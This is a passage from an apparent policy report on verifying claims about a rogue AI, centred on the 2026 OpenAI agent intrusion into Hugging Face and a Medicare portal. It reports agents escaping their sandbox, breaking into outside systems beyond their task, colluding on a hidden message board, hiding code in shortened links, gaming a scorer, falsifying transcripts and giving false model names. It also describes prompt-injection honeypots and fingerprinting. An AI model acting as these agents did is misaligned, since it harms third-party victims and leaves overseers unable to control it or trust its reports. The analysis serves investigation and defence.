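Other interviewees were more doubtful. A software engineer thought it futile to try to tell agents from people by their technical traces, because both use the same devices and interfaces. A security engineer recalled years of failed attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically, and said that signatures written by people for known threats had worked better. Bollinger and colleagues call their framework exploratory and say that nobody has validated it against a real loss of control, because none had been confirmed when they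 wrote in June 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion came a month later, and its logs offer a first chance to test some of the traces.

### Who holds the records and who can release them

The neutral body cannot order anyone to produce a record, but a neutral government usually can within its own territory. For each source, the body therefore needs to find out whether the holder is within reach of a government that will help. Bollinger and colleagues deliberately left jurisdiction out of their study, so this outline is based on how courts generally work, and a neutral state's own lawyers would have to check it.

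Investigators can start with victims' logs, which record which addresses connected, when, and often which commands ran. If hospitals in three neutral countries logged the same unusual intrusion in the same week, the activity is almost certainly real. Whether an AI was behind it is less clear, partly because security teams do not normally record whether an attacker used AI, since it makes no difference to their job of ending the break-in. One interviewee expected a rogue agent to repair the flaw it had used, to lock out later intruders. Bollinger and colleagues see no direct human parallel for this, but criminals have also kept rivals out by repairing machines they had taken over.

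If a victim in a neutral country refuses to hand over its logs, its government can probably order it to. A victim in A or B will release only what its government allows. Logs are weak evidence of where traffic originated, because an address in one of B's data centres may belong to a machine that only relays it. A single victim can easily rewrite a log file, but planting matching records with several unconnected victims is much harder, so the number of independent victims matters more than the volume of logs.

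Third-party hosts are companies whose services the agent uses without necessarily attacking them, such as email companies and code repositories. They hold account histories, login addresses and, most usefully, the text sent or posted from each account. Willison, a software developer with a widely read weblog, describes an agent that emailed both maintainers of a shared project under invented personas while trying to get malicious code into it. Such messages are evidence that the activity is real, and their wording may help to show that an AI wrote them. A court where the host is based can usually compel it to produce them. Anyone can cheaply open an account and post machine-written messages, but only the host, or someone who has broken into it, can make a new account look two years old.

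Domain and certificate records are open to everyone, so experts don't have to compel anyone to hand them over. Databases of past domain lookups list which website names pointed to which internet addresses and when. Certificate logs are public lists of the digital certificates that let browsers check a site's identity. If A says that the AI set up a control server on 3 June, these records can show whether the server's name existed by then. They can also link servers in different countries that share a name or certificate. One interviewee suggested that agents might have recognisable habits, such as a preference for certain domain names or misplaced emojis in routine system checks, though the paper's only evidence for the emojis is that one anecdote. Almost anyone can register a new name for a few dollars, so these records are much better evidence of dates and connections than of who or what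 was responsible.

Cloud and payment records in neutral countries are harder to obtain but usually worth the effort. A cloud company has records of who opened an account, who paid, which machines the customer rented and when those machines ran. These records might identify the AI's operator. If the AI has copied itself to a rented server in a neutral country, the government there may be able to have the server's disk and memory preserved. The neutral body could then examine a copy of the program without entering A or B, although a government with access to the weights might be tempted to keep them.

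None of this shows that the AI is in B's data centres, because the cloud company's records cover only its own machines. A court in a neutral country can order the local branch of a foreign company to produce records, but if the head office is in A or B, that country's government may forbid the company to comply. A forger can rent a server under someone else's name fairly cheaply, but would need access to both the cloud company's and the bank's records to alter them so that they agree. An inference provider's records raise the same legal problem, and anyone can open an account and send requests that resemble the AI's.

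### Decoys that attract AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy computer with no real users, set up to record whoever attacks it. The neutral body could run its own honeypots or collect records from existing operators in neutral countries, without either belligerent's permission. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early honeypot designed to catch AI agents, which Reworr and Volkov ran for the research organisation Palisade Research.

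Researchers put deliberately weak servers on ten internet addresses and hid instructions in the welcome message, in some files and in the output of common commands. The instructions told any language model reading them to enter an odd command. This technique is called prompt injection. An ordinary script would not follow the instructions, but a curious person might, so the experiment also measured response times. Test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type. Most ordinary scripts were just as fast, so both tests are needed to tell an agent from a person or a script.

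In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which 8 looked like possible AI agents. One attacker obeyed the hidden instruction but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. By December 2025 the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones, meaning visitors that passed both tests. Nobody knew what the visitors really were, so the experiment could not measure an error rate. The rate of false alarms would have to be extremely low, because a test that wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in 100,000 would have produced about 81 false alarms in the first three months, ten times the number of suspected agents.

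Hidden instructions have since become more likely to alert an AI that it is being tested. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had agents built on five models attack a decoy that used a prompt injection to ask for their model's name. None gave the true name in 30 runs, but 27 times they sent empty or false answers, which would still have marked them as AI. However, all of them recognised the injection during the attack, and in 12 of the 21 runs that could be fairly judged, they went on to call the machine a trap.

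Other decoys are designed to keep an agent engaged for longer, which gives the neutral body more to analyse. *Honeyval* (2026) compared decoys that follow fixed rules with decoys in which a language model writes the replies. Most attacking agents sent many more requests to the decoys that used a language model, and few recognised them as decoys.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven AI browsing agents with a group of human users as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a website that recorded their behaviour. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. The paper's method detected all seven agents, while a commercial bot detector from Cloudflare detected one. The neutral body would need to know how often such a method mistakes a person for an agent. The result may not apply to A's case, because an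 AI that breaks into servers with text commands does not use a mouse.

None of these experiments tested whether a state's hackers and their scripts could be mistaken for an autonomous AI, the error that would matter most in a war. A decoy also works only if it is running before the AI arrives and the AI visits it. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that Palisade's servers, which were open to the whole internet, would miss attackers who go after better protected targets. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents now, which would give a future neutral body something to compare A's records with. Even a perfect detection would show only that an AI visited the decoy, and A could send an agent of its own for a few dollars.

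### Identifying the model

If the same model turns up at several victims, A's account of a single spreading system becomes more plausible. If no company has released that model, its developer should be asked to explain. Researchers call this identification fingerprinting, and it is easiest with access to a model's weights or internal workings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that fingerprinting from outputs alone is less reliable because the same model can answer differently each time. The neutral body has less to work with than most researchers, because it can't inspect the model or choose the questions and sees only what the agent does to other people's systems.

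Long pieces of text can still help identify the model that wrote them. Pasquini and colleagues report that Mingjie Sun and colleagues distinguished the models of five companies with 97 per cent accuracy from the text of their answers. *FDLLM* (2025) assembled 90,000 text samples from 20 models for the same purpose. But an attacking agent rarely writes long text to its victims, so Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that give it a reason to write.

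In one decoy, a server offers access keys to visitors who first name their model and then write an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. The researchers tested 15 models in several harnesses and had the agents carry out seven kinds of attack. If an agent gave a believable model name, the researchers accepted it. Otherwise they compared its text with samples from known models by counting short sequences of letters. The combined method identified the right model in 90 to 92 per cent of runs on two decoys.

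Most of that success came from agents telling the truth about their names. Guesses based on writing style alone were right in 36 to 54 per cent of runs, against about 7 per cent for random guessing. Agents gave at least one false name in 32 per cent of runs without any instruction to lie. In a smaller test, the researchers told agents built on six models to give a particular false name. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95 to 8 per cent, while the accuracy of guesses from writing style fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. A name in a log is therefore poor evidence on its own, particularly if A supplied the log. Writing style is harder to fake, but an accuracy of 36 per cent is too low for a finding that might justify shutting down a data centre.

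Commands generally reveal less than prose because there are fewer sensible ways to write them. Two models that want to list the files in a folder will probably type the same thing, but two models that write a risk assessment choose different words, details and order. Pasquini and colleagues express this with the total variation distance, which compares how often two agents would enter each possible input:

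TV = ½ × the sum of the differences in probability, ignoring signs

The total variation distance between two agents is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if their inputs never overlap. In an invented example, one model types a command in its short form 60 per cent of the time and in its long form 40 per cent, while another uses each half the time. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. An observer who sees one command, and initially thinks the two models equally likely, can guess which model typed it correctly at most (1 + 0.1)/2 = 55 per cent of the time. If the distance between the same models' written notes is 0.8, an observer who sees one note can guess correctly at most 90 per cent of the time.

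Many commands together can still be distinctive. Pasquini and colleagues report that *Trace* (2026), by Murali Ediga and Sudipta Chattopadhyay, identified the right model family from shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) in 98 per cent of sessions. It covered only seven models, one from each family, and used the same single attack scenario in training and testing. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the models behind browsing agents from what the agents do on a web page, without asking them questions. Pasquini and colleagues also recorded shell commands but did not try to identify models from them, so their work does not directly compare commands with prose.

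All these methods need samples from the model in question. A secret military model will not be in anyone's collection, so a method that always picks the closest match will misidentify it. *Known By Their Actions* addresses this by leaving out one agent at a time and checking whether the method flags it as unknown. The neutral body should insist on a method that can answer "unknown", and on seeing how often this works.

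Identifying the model or recognising a hacking group's usual techniques would not identify the operator, because AI agents can imitate those techniques. In one set of experiments in *Synthetic APTs* (2026), agents imitating known groups got deep into the target networks, and 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques they used matched the groups' official profiles.

### Which source supports which proposition

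The table rates each source on the assumption that its records are genuine. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and have not been measured.

| Source | The activity is real | An AI carries it out | Nobody who directs it can stop it | It is in the named data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' logs | Strong if several victims agree | Some | None | Weak, the address may be a relay |
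| Third-party hosts | Strong | Some, more if there is prose | Weak | Weak |
| Domain and certificate records | Some | Weak | None | Weak |
| Cloud and payment records | Strong | Some | Some, if they identify the operator | Strong for the company's own buildings, none for B's |
| Inference provider's records | Strong | Strong | Some, if the operator cancels its access | Some, if requests come from B's addresses |
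| Decoys | Some | Strong if the agent responds to the test | None | Weak, the address may be a relay |

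## What outsiders could tell in the 2026 AI agent intrusions

Those ratings are untested, but one real case allows a rough check. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to work out from its own side what had attacked it. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, so Hugging Face's early conclusions can be compared with what OpenAI later disclosed.

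### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, after detecting it earlier that week. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system ran the attack from start to finish. The company did not know which model powered the agents and did not name an operator.

Hugging Face's disclosure only briefly explains why the company attributed the intrusion to AI agents. The attacker had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), and its control servers kept moving between public services. Hackers with good automation might leave similar traces. Hugging Face was right that AI agents were responsible, but outsiders could not verify this on 16 July because the disclosure did not include the log.

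Hugging Face's guesses about the attacker were less accurate. The company thought the agents ran on a harness built for security research, which was close, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It considered two possibilities for the model, a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. About 95 per cent of the agents actually ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one. OpenAI was running them itself and had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. Hugging Face had not mentioned that a developer's experiment might have gone wrong. A neutral body could make the same mistake even with a longer list of suspects, so it should reserve some probability for an explanation that nobody has suggested yet.

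Hugging Face used AI for most of the analysis and finished in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to read the log, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator who submits attack commands from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log from leaving the company. A neutral body would probably run into the same refusals, so it needs a suitable model on its own computers before a claim arrives. In a war between the United States and China, the body would be wise to run one model from each country and compare the results.

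### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found the first evidence that its own agents were involved, according to its August technical report.

The company had already missed several warnings. On about 26 May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an internal software store crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the store offline and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next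 day agents had found another way out.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board at the time, or understand how much the agents were communicating. On 17 July they could have sincerely told a neutral body that OpenAI had nothing to do with the attack. An operator's honest denial is therefore weak evidence, even when the operator holds the records that would disprove it.

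The alert that finally led OpenAI to identify the attacker came on 19 July and did not directly involve Hugging Face. Agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research network. Investigators traced this to an account at an outside storage service, where agents had been keeping files. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials (the passwords and keys that give access to its systems), so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. It told OpenAI that the same storage account, and the network name of an internal OpenAI system, had turned up in its evidence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered it was the attacker when it tried to warn Hugging Face.

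Each company had part of the answer. The name of an OpenAI machine in Hugging Face's evidence was a good lead, but anyone who knows such a name can plant it. The credentials were better evidence because each company had found them in a separate investigation. In a war, one side would have to volunteer its part of such a match, even if that part incriminated it, as OpenAI's did.

OpenAI publicly admitted on 21 July that a combination of its models had driven the incident during an internal test, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes this as the part of the story Hugging Face could not supply. Nine days passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's machines and OpenAI's recognition of them, compared with the 24 hours A's message gives B.

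### Traces on other people's computers

On 27 July Hugging Face published a much more detailed timeline. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company sorted into roughly 6,280 clusters. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it reconstructed these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The sandbox belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left an application open to the internet, and an agent broke into it and used it as a base for the attack.

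This is the best example so far of an outside trace. A neutral body could have asked the sandbox's owner for those logs without entering the networks of Hugging Face or OpenAI, if somebody had told it where to look. But Hugging Face wrote the timeline after OpenAI had explained what the test was, so it was not purely an outsider's work. The timeline also left a gap at the start. A day later, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) noted that OpenAI had yet to give details of how the agents got out of OpenAI's sandbox.

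Another outsider, a security company, had collected evidence without knowing what it was. Its automatic monitoring had copied files from two public repositories where the agents stored their tools and results. It catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. The upload times span 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8 per cent of an attack that lasted some 108 hours. By luck, they fall in the phase when the agents were gaining the most access. Such a collection is especially useful to a neutral body because the company made it before there was a dispute, when it had no reason to favour one side.

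More evidence was publicly accessible for two months. In September, engineers at a start-up called Parse learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June, and started looking for traces. They found long chains of shortened web links in which agents had hidden pieces of code. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, the engineers and several AI researchers scanned millions of links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code. One of the first chains they decoded referred to OpenAI's internal software store. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found itself. It already knew that the agents used link shorteners, but it didn't know about this collection.

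From July onwards, anyone could in principle have found a clue that pointed to OpenAI. But the Parse engineers already knew whose agents they were looking for. An investigator in mid-July would have had no particular reason to search millions of shortened links.

The links also record only what the agents tried to run, so finding more of them would not show what worked. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, which carries a New York Times article, reports that it is unclear whether some of the attempts succeeded, including one to download private messages from Hugging Face's staff. A neutral body would need the victim's logs to find out.

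### Six days inside OpenAI

The closest outside investigation was by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board. They published their findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

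About 1,200 agents, including the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Many had received ExploitGym tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for ways to cheat. They had been instructed to use only one specified weakness in the target program. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but did it anyway, partly to help the other agents.

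OpenAI said in July that its models wanted secret information to help them cheat, and Hugging Face, the victim, concluded that they aimed to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Both companies were right about the cheating, but Hugging Face got the specific aim wrong even though it had 17,600 actions to examine. Experts who try to infer a state's intentions from an attack log could also misread them.

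#### How reliable the findings are

The transcripts were far too long for Wijk and two colleagues to read, so they gave most of the work to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and some of their mistakes went unnoticed for a while. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case in which it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have caught one.

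Still, they could not have done the work in that time without AI, and OpenAI had the same problem. SC Media reports that the company was using AI to review more than 7 billion logs. A neutral body could reduce the risk of relying on AI by giving the same records to models from different developers and having people check every passage that a finding depends on.

The agents had also falsified some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, parts of the record did not match what the agent had done. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the reasoning they saw was about fooling the scorer, not people, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases. Experts therefore have to consider the AI itself as a possible forger.

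Wijk and colleagues checked whether their records were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, although many transcripts lacked small parts. The method is simple enough for a neutral body to copy, and it works well for detecting careless omissions. But both sets of records came from OpenAI, so if the company had removed the same agents from both, the check would not necessarily have exposed it.

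For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Until the third visit, they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of others their assignments. If the investigators had stopped after two days, as originally planned, they would have misunderstood how the agents organised themselves. A first answer delivered within A's deadline could easily contain an error of this size, and the neutral body should tell both sides this when it delivers the answer.

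#### The dispute over the terms

The terms of this investigation can reasonably be criticised. OpenAI defined the period, which left out the message boards of May and the takeover of its own systems after 13 July. The agreement covered only seven questions about the models and their behaviour, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the steps it took afterwards. Readers therefore could not learn from the independent investigators whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June or whether the eventual shutdown had worked.

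OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms, and it commented on emphasis and tone. The investigators stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. That helps, but a reader who distrusts the investigators cannot check it.

METR says in its defence that it took no payment apart from the credits and received more access than it was first promised. OpenAI invited the team back twice, supplied the broader records METR had asked for and let its own researchers answer questions. METR also wants companies to keep reporting such incidents voluntarily. Wijk and colleagues say that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

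This is a reasonable bargain for a voluntary arrangement in peacetime, since the alternative was probably no outside investigation at all. It would not be good enough for A and B. If a neutral body admitted softening its wording to stay on good terms with a company in A, B could dismiss the report for that reason alone. The minimum terms listed earlier would avoid much of the problem.

For a full inquiry, METR wants outside experts to have more access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also wants independent researchers to lead such inquiries or at least review them in depth. Wijk and colleagues could not even send questions to the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. A belligerent is unlikely to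 grant any of this access, and even query-only access would raise problems. But METR's list is meant to help investigators find out why a model misbehaves. The neutral body mainly needs to know who can stop the model, so the shutdown records matter more than the training data.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days. The Australian government did not notice one at all until OpenAI wrote to it.

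Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

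| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness that OpenAI described | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

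OpenAI found the incident while looking back over billions of agent runs, so a delay of some weeks is understandable. The 29 days between the internal record and the email are harder to justify. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the late notice, and that investigators would look into why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

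The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody acted on it for almost 36 hours. If it had carried A's demand, the deadline would have passed before anyone in B read it. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

On 15 September, the agency confirmed the weakness in the portal. This made OpenAI's account more believable, but it showed only that someone could have broken in. For the other details, the government initially depended on OpenAI, whose agent had carried out the intrusion.

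The difference between the two cases probably has a lot to do with how conspicuous the activity was. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for days, while a single agent read some files in the Medicare portal. An AI hiding in B's data centres might behave more like the single agent, in which case the number of victims who have reported anything would be a poor guide to how far it has spread. OpenAI's own list of victims is still incomplete. DT Next reports that the company told the New York Times in September that it expected to take months to verify all the cases and notify the third parties affected.

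### How the four propositions fared

If A had sent its message in July about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a neutral body would have reached its answers on different dates.

| Proposition | True? | When the answer was known | Was outside evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity is real | Yes | By 16 July | Yes, the victim's logs |
| An AI carries it out | Yes | The victim concluded it by 16 July, the operator confirmed it on 21 July | Enough to convince the victim, not enough for others to check |
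| Nobody who directs it can stop it | No | Between 20 and 29 July | No |
| It is present in the named networks | Yes, in different senses | By 16 July for Hugging Face, 20 July for OpenAI | Yes for the victim's network, no for the operator's |

The victim's correct answer on the second proposition is encouraging, but a neutral body can't infer from one case how often victims would blame an AI for the work of people. The transcripts, which OpenAI could have withheld, later supplied much stronger evidence because they contained the agents' instructions and their reasoning at each step.

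An outsider could easily have misjudged whether anyone could control the agents. Nobody at OpenAI tried to stop the attack, so it continued for days without anyone intervening, which could have looked like an AI that nobody could stop. The attack then faded on 12 and 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. A large number of agents had reached the end of their runs early on 12 July, though Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended at once, and Hugging Face also removed the intruders from its systems. An outsider who saw only that the activity had stopped might have concluded that an operator had called it off.

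OpenAI's ordinary means of stopping the tests worked once it tried them, though not all at once. It began on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July the company found and stopped one more version. The agents had also left working keys behind. On 19 July, agents built on a different model had already found some of these and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. An operator that has stopped every copy of one model may therefore still have to deal with things those copies left behind that other agents can use.

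The agents that newspapers called rogue were, on the definition used here, an authorised system that had gone beyond its scope, because the operator could stop them. The evidence that it could comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but the independent investigation by METR and Redwood had no mandate to examine the shutdown, which bears on the hardest of the four propositions to prove.

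The companies involved were willing to help each other, and their countries were not at war. OpenAI reported the stolen credentials, Hugging Face compared findings with OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI then admitted responsibility within a day. If Hugging Face had been in B and OpenAI in A, A's government could have forbidden the first call, and B might have retaliated before anyone made it. The nine days that recognition took are therefore closer to a best case than to what a neutral body should expect in wartime. Neither intrusion shows how long the work would take if an operator stayed silent, or whether it would succeed at all.

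The fourth proposition was less simple in these intrusions than A's message assumes. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and Hugging Face's network held only a small program that collected their commands and sent back the results. The agents also had a base in the sandbox on Modal and kept files at the storage service. If Hugging Face had switched off every affected machine, the agents would have lost access to its network but carried on elsewhere. The same could be true of the three data centres in B. If they contain only programs that carry out commands from a model elsewhere, shutting them down would stop B's army's trains but not the AI. For each data centre, the neutral body should therefore say whether it has evidence that the model itself runs there or only that programs there carry out its commands.

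## Testing whether evidence from a belligerent is genuine

A hospital in a neutral country has little reason to forge its own logs, so the neutral body can accept them after ordinary checks. The records that A attached to its message need much closer examination, because A wants B to act on them and was the only one holding them before it sent them. The same goes for anything B hands over to show that its data centres are free of the rogue AI.

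Weapons inspectors have often had to judge evidence from governments that wanted a particular answer. Their cases suggest five tests: where the evidence came from, who has held it since, whether its parts are consistent, whether it matches records that the supplier does not control, and what a forger would have had to know. The quickest tests come first, since a file that A refuses to explain may not be worth a week of laboratory work.

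### Where the evidence came from

By early 2003 several states had given the IAEA forged documents about an agreement under which Niger would sell uranium to Iraq. The United States had received its copies from another government. It passed them on in February with a warning that they might not be genuine, according to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). An honest intermediary does not make a document genuine, and several states that pass on the same document are still only one source.

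The neutral body should therefore ask A for the earliest form of each record. A copy of the disk from the machine that logged the traffic is much better than a spreadsheet made from it, because the disk also holds thousands of details that nobody chose to include. A should name the person who exported the records and say whether any of them came from another state or a company.

A may refuse in order to protect a spy or a tapped cable. The IAEA faced the same difficulty when it investigated whether Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. A member state had given it more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) says that the agency met this state several times, asked what forensic tests the state had run, and tried to learn more about the sources. After comparing the documents with other material,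 the agency found the information "overall, credible".

Iran said the documents were forged. It complained in a November 2011 note that the United States had never given the IAEA an original and that the agency had never given Iran one (IAEA, *Communication du 8 décembre 2011 reçue de la mission permanente*, 2012). Iran asked how the agency could support allegations without authenticated originals and then expect the accused country to prove its innocence.

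This objection is fair, because experts cannot test the ink on a photocopy and can learn little about a computer file's history from a printout. But a spy who copies documents usually leaves the originals in place, so one would expect the originals to be unavailable whether the copies are genuine or forged. The neutral body should at least let B's experts examine the copies it relies on.

Iran also argued, more specifically, that someone had forged the handwritten notes on a copy of a May 2003 letter, according to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), an article that strongly favours Iran. Whether or not Iran was right, altering a genuine document is much easier than inventing one. A could take the real log of a break-in and add a single line that names the data centre with the train schedules. The neutral body therefore has to authenticate the lines that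 matter, since finding that the file is mostly genuine is not enough.

### Who has held it since

A chain of custody records who held a piece of evidence, when, and how they protected it from change. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate for the treaty that bans these weapons, recently checked one during a war. Ukraine had accused Russia of dropping grenades filled with CS, a tear gas the treaty prohibits as a method of warfare, and asked the OPCW to test samples Ukraine had collected itself.

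On 20 September 2024, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone and then something landing in their trench. Ukrainian investigators arrived two days later, filmed themselves collecting a grenade and two soil samples, and sealed each item. The OPCW later sent a team, which checked that the seals were intact and put each sample in a second sealed package (OPCW, 2024). The OPCW's laboratory divided the samples between two outside laboratories, which worked separately.

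The team also compared the dates and places stored in the photographs and videos with Ukraine's written records. It filmed the messages about the grenade on witnesses' phones and interviewed four people with only an interpreter present. Both laboratories found CS in the grenade and in the stained soil next to it. The second soil sample, taken about ten metres away, was a control to show whether CS was present throughout the trench. One laboratory found a trace of CS in that sample, and the other did not report any.

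This custody record starts about 43 hours after the grenade landed. Guards heard the object land shortly before 16:38 on 20 September, and investigators began work at 11:54 on 22 September. In between, the grenade lay in a trench that one belligerent controlled. The OPCW therefore qualified its finding, corroborating the chain of custody "as reported by Ukraine". A later case was better documented. On 28 February 2025, guards near Mariivka photographed a downed drone and two grenades within about an hour of spotting the drone, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025). Investigators arrived the next day and filmed with several cameras at once, and the OPCW compared the recordings.

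The OPCW also became more careful about digital evidence. In 2024 it wrote that the data stored in photos and videos identify the time and place "with certainty". That was too strong, because free software can rewrite such data, and the June 2025 report omits the words. An inspectorate is easier to trust when it publishes its small errors, as the OPCW (2025) did in March 2025 when it corrected a laboratory result in its second report on Ukraine. One laboratory had found CS itself in a soil sample, but the report had listed only a breakdown product of CS.

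Russia objected, in a statement that the state news agency TASS published, that the OPCW's methods violated the chain of custody and that its report did not explain where, when and how experts had obtained the evidence. The OPCW's reports of November 2024 and June 2025 do give places, dates and lists of what Ukraine handed over, but they cannot rule out that somebody placed the grenades there before the first photograph. The OPCW did not claim to have ruled this out, and it stressed that it was not trying to identify the source of the chemical, according to The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Banned Gas Found in Ukraine Samples* (2024).

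Ukraine also chose which samples to submit. In a statement to the OPCW, Ukraine (2026) counts more than 12,500 incidents with chemical munitions, while the OPCW's three reports cover only a handful. Likewise, A could hand over the ten records that look most like an AI and withhold a thousand that look like people. The neutral body should ask for all records from a period it chooses.

For computer records, good custody means that two people from different countries copy the disk, note its digital fingerprint on the spot and each keep a copy. If A exported its records on 1 June and nobody sealed them until 10 June, the body has to assume that A could have changed them in those nine days.

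### Whether its parts agree

The documents about Iran described research, development and testing over several years, and included the sort of everyday letters that a real programme produces. The IAEA also noticed that the dimensions of an explosive device in one set of information fitted the missile payload described in another. Details like these are difficult to keep consistent in a forgery, particularly one written by several people.

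According to Iran, the IAEA wrote in May 2008 that it had not shown Iran any document that administratively linked the uranium project with the explosives tests and the missile work. Iran took this as proof that the documents did not form a coherent whole. The IAEA confirms that it could not demonstrate a connection between the uranium and missile projects at the time, but reports that it later saw documents that established one.

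Later documents that fill gaps in A's evidence may be genuine or forged. An investigation of a real programme tends to turn up more documents over time, and some of them will fill gaps, but a forger who hears about a gap can also fill it. The neutral body can reduce the risk of forgery by collecting or sealing all of A's evidence at the start, before it tells A which parts seem to be missing.

Small errors in computer records should also be consistent. If a server's clock runs four seconds slow, it should be about four seconds slow in every log that involves that server, including logs from other companies. Someone who types in false entries may forget to reproduce the error.

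Language models have made consistency much easier to fake. A thousand pages of matching letters would have taken a team of forgers months in 2005, but a model can draft them in an afternoon. A could also stage the whole break-in on its own computers and hand over the real logs, which would agree with each other. And the AI may have changed the records itself, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts. Consistency therefore proves little now, but checking for it is still worthwhile because it catches careless forgeries.

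### Whether it agrees with other people's records

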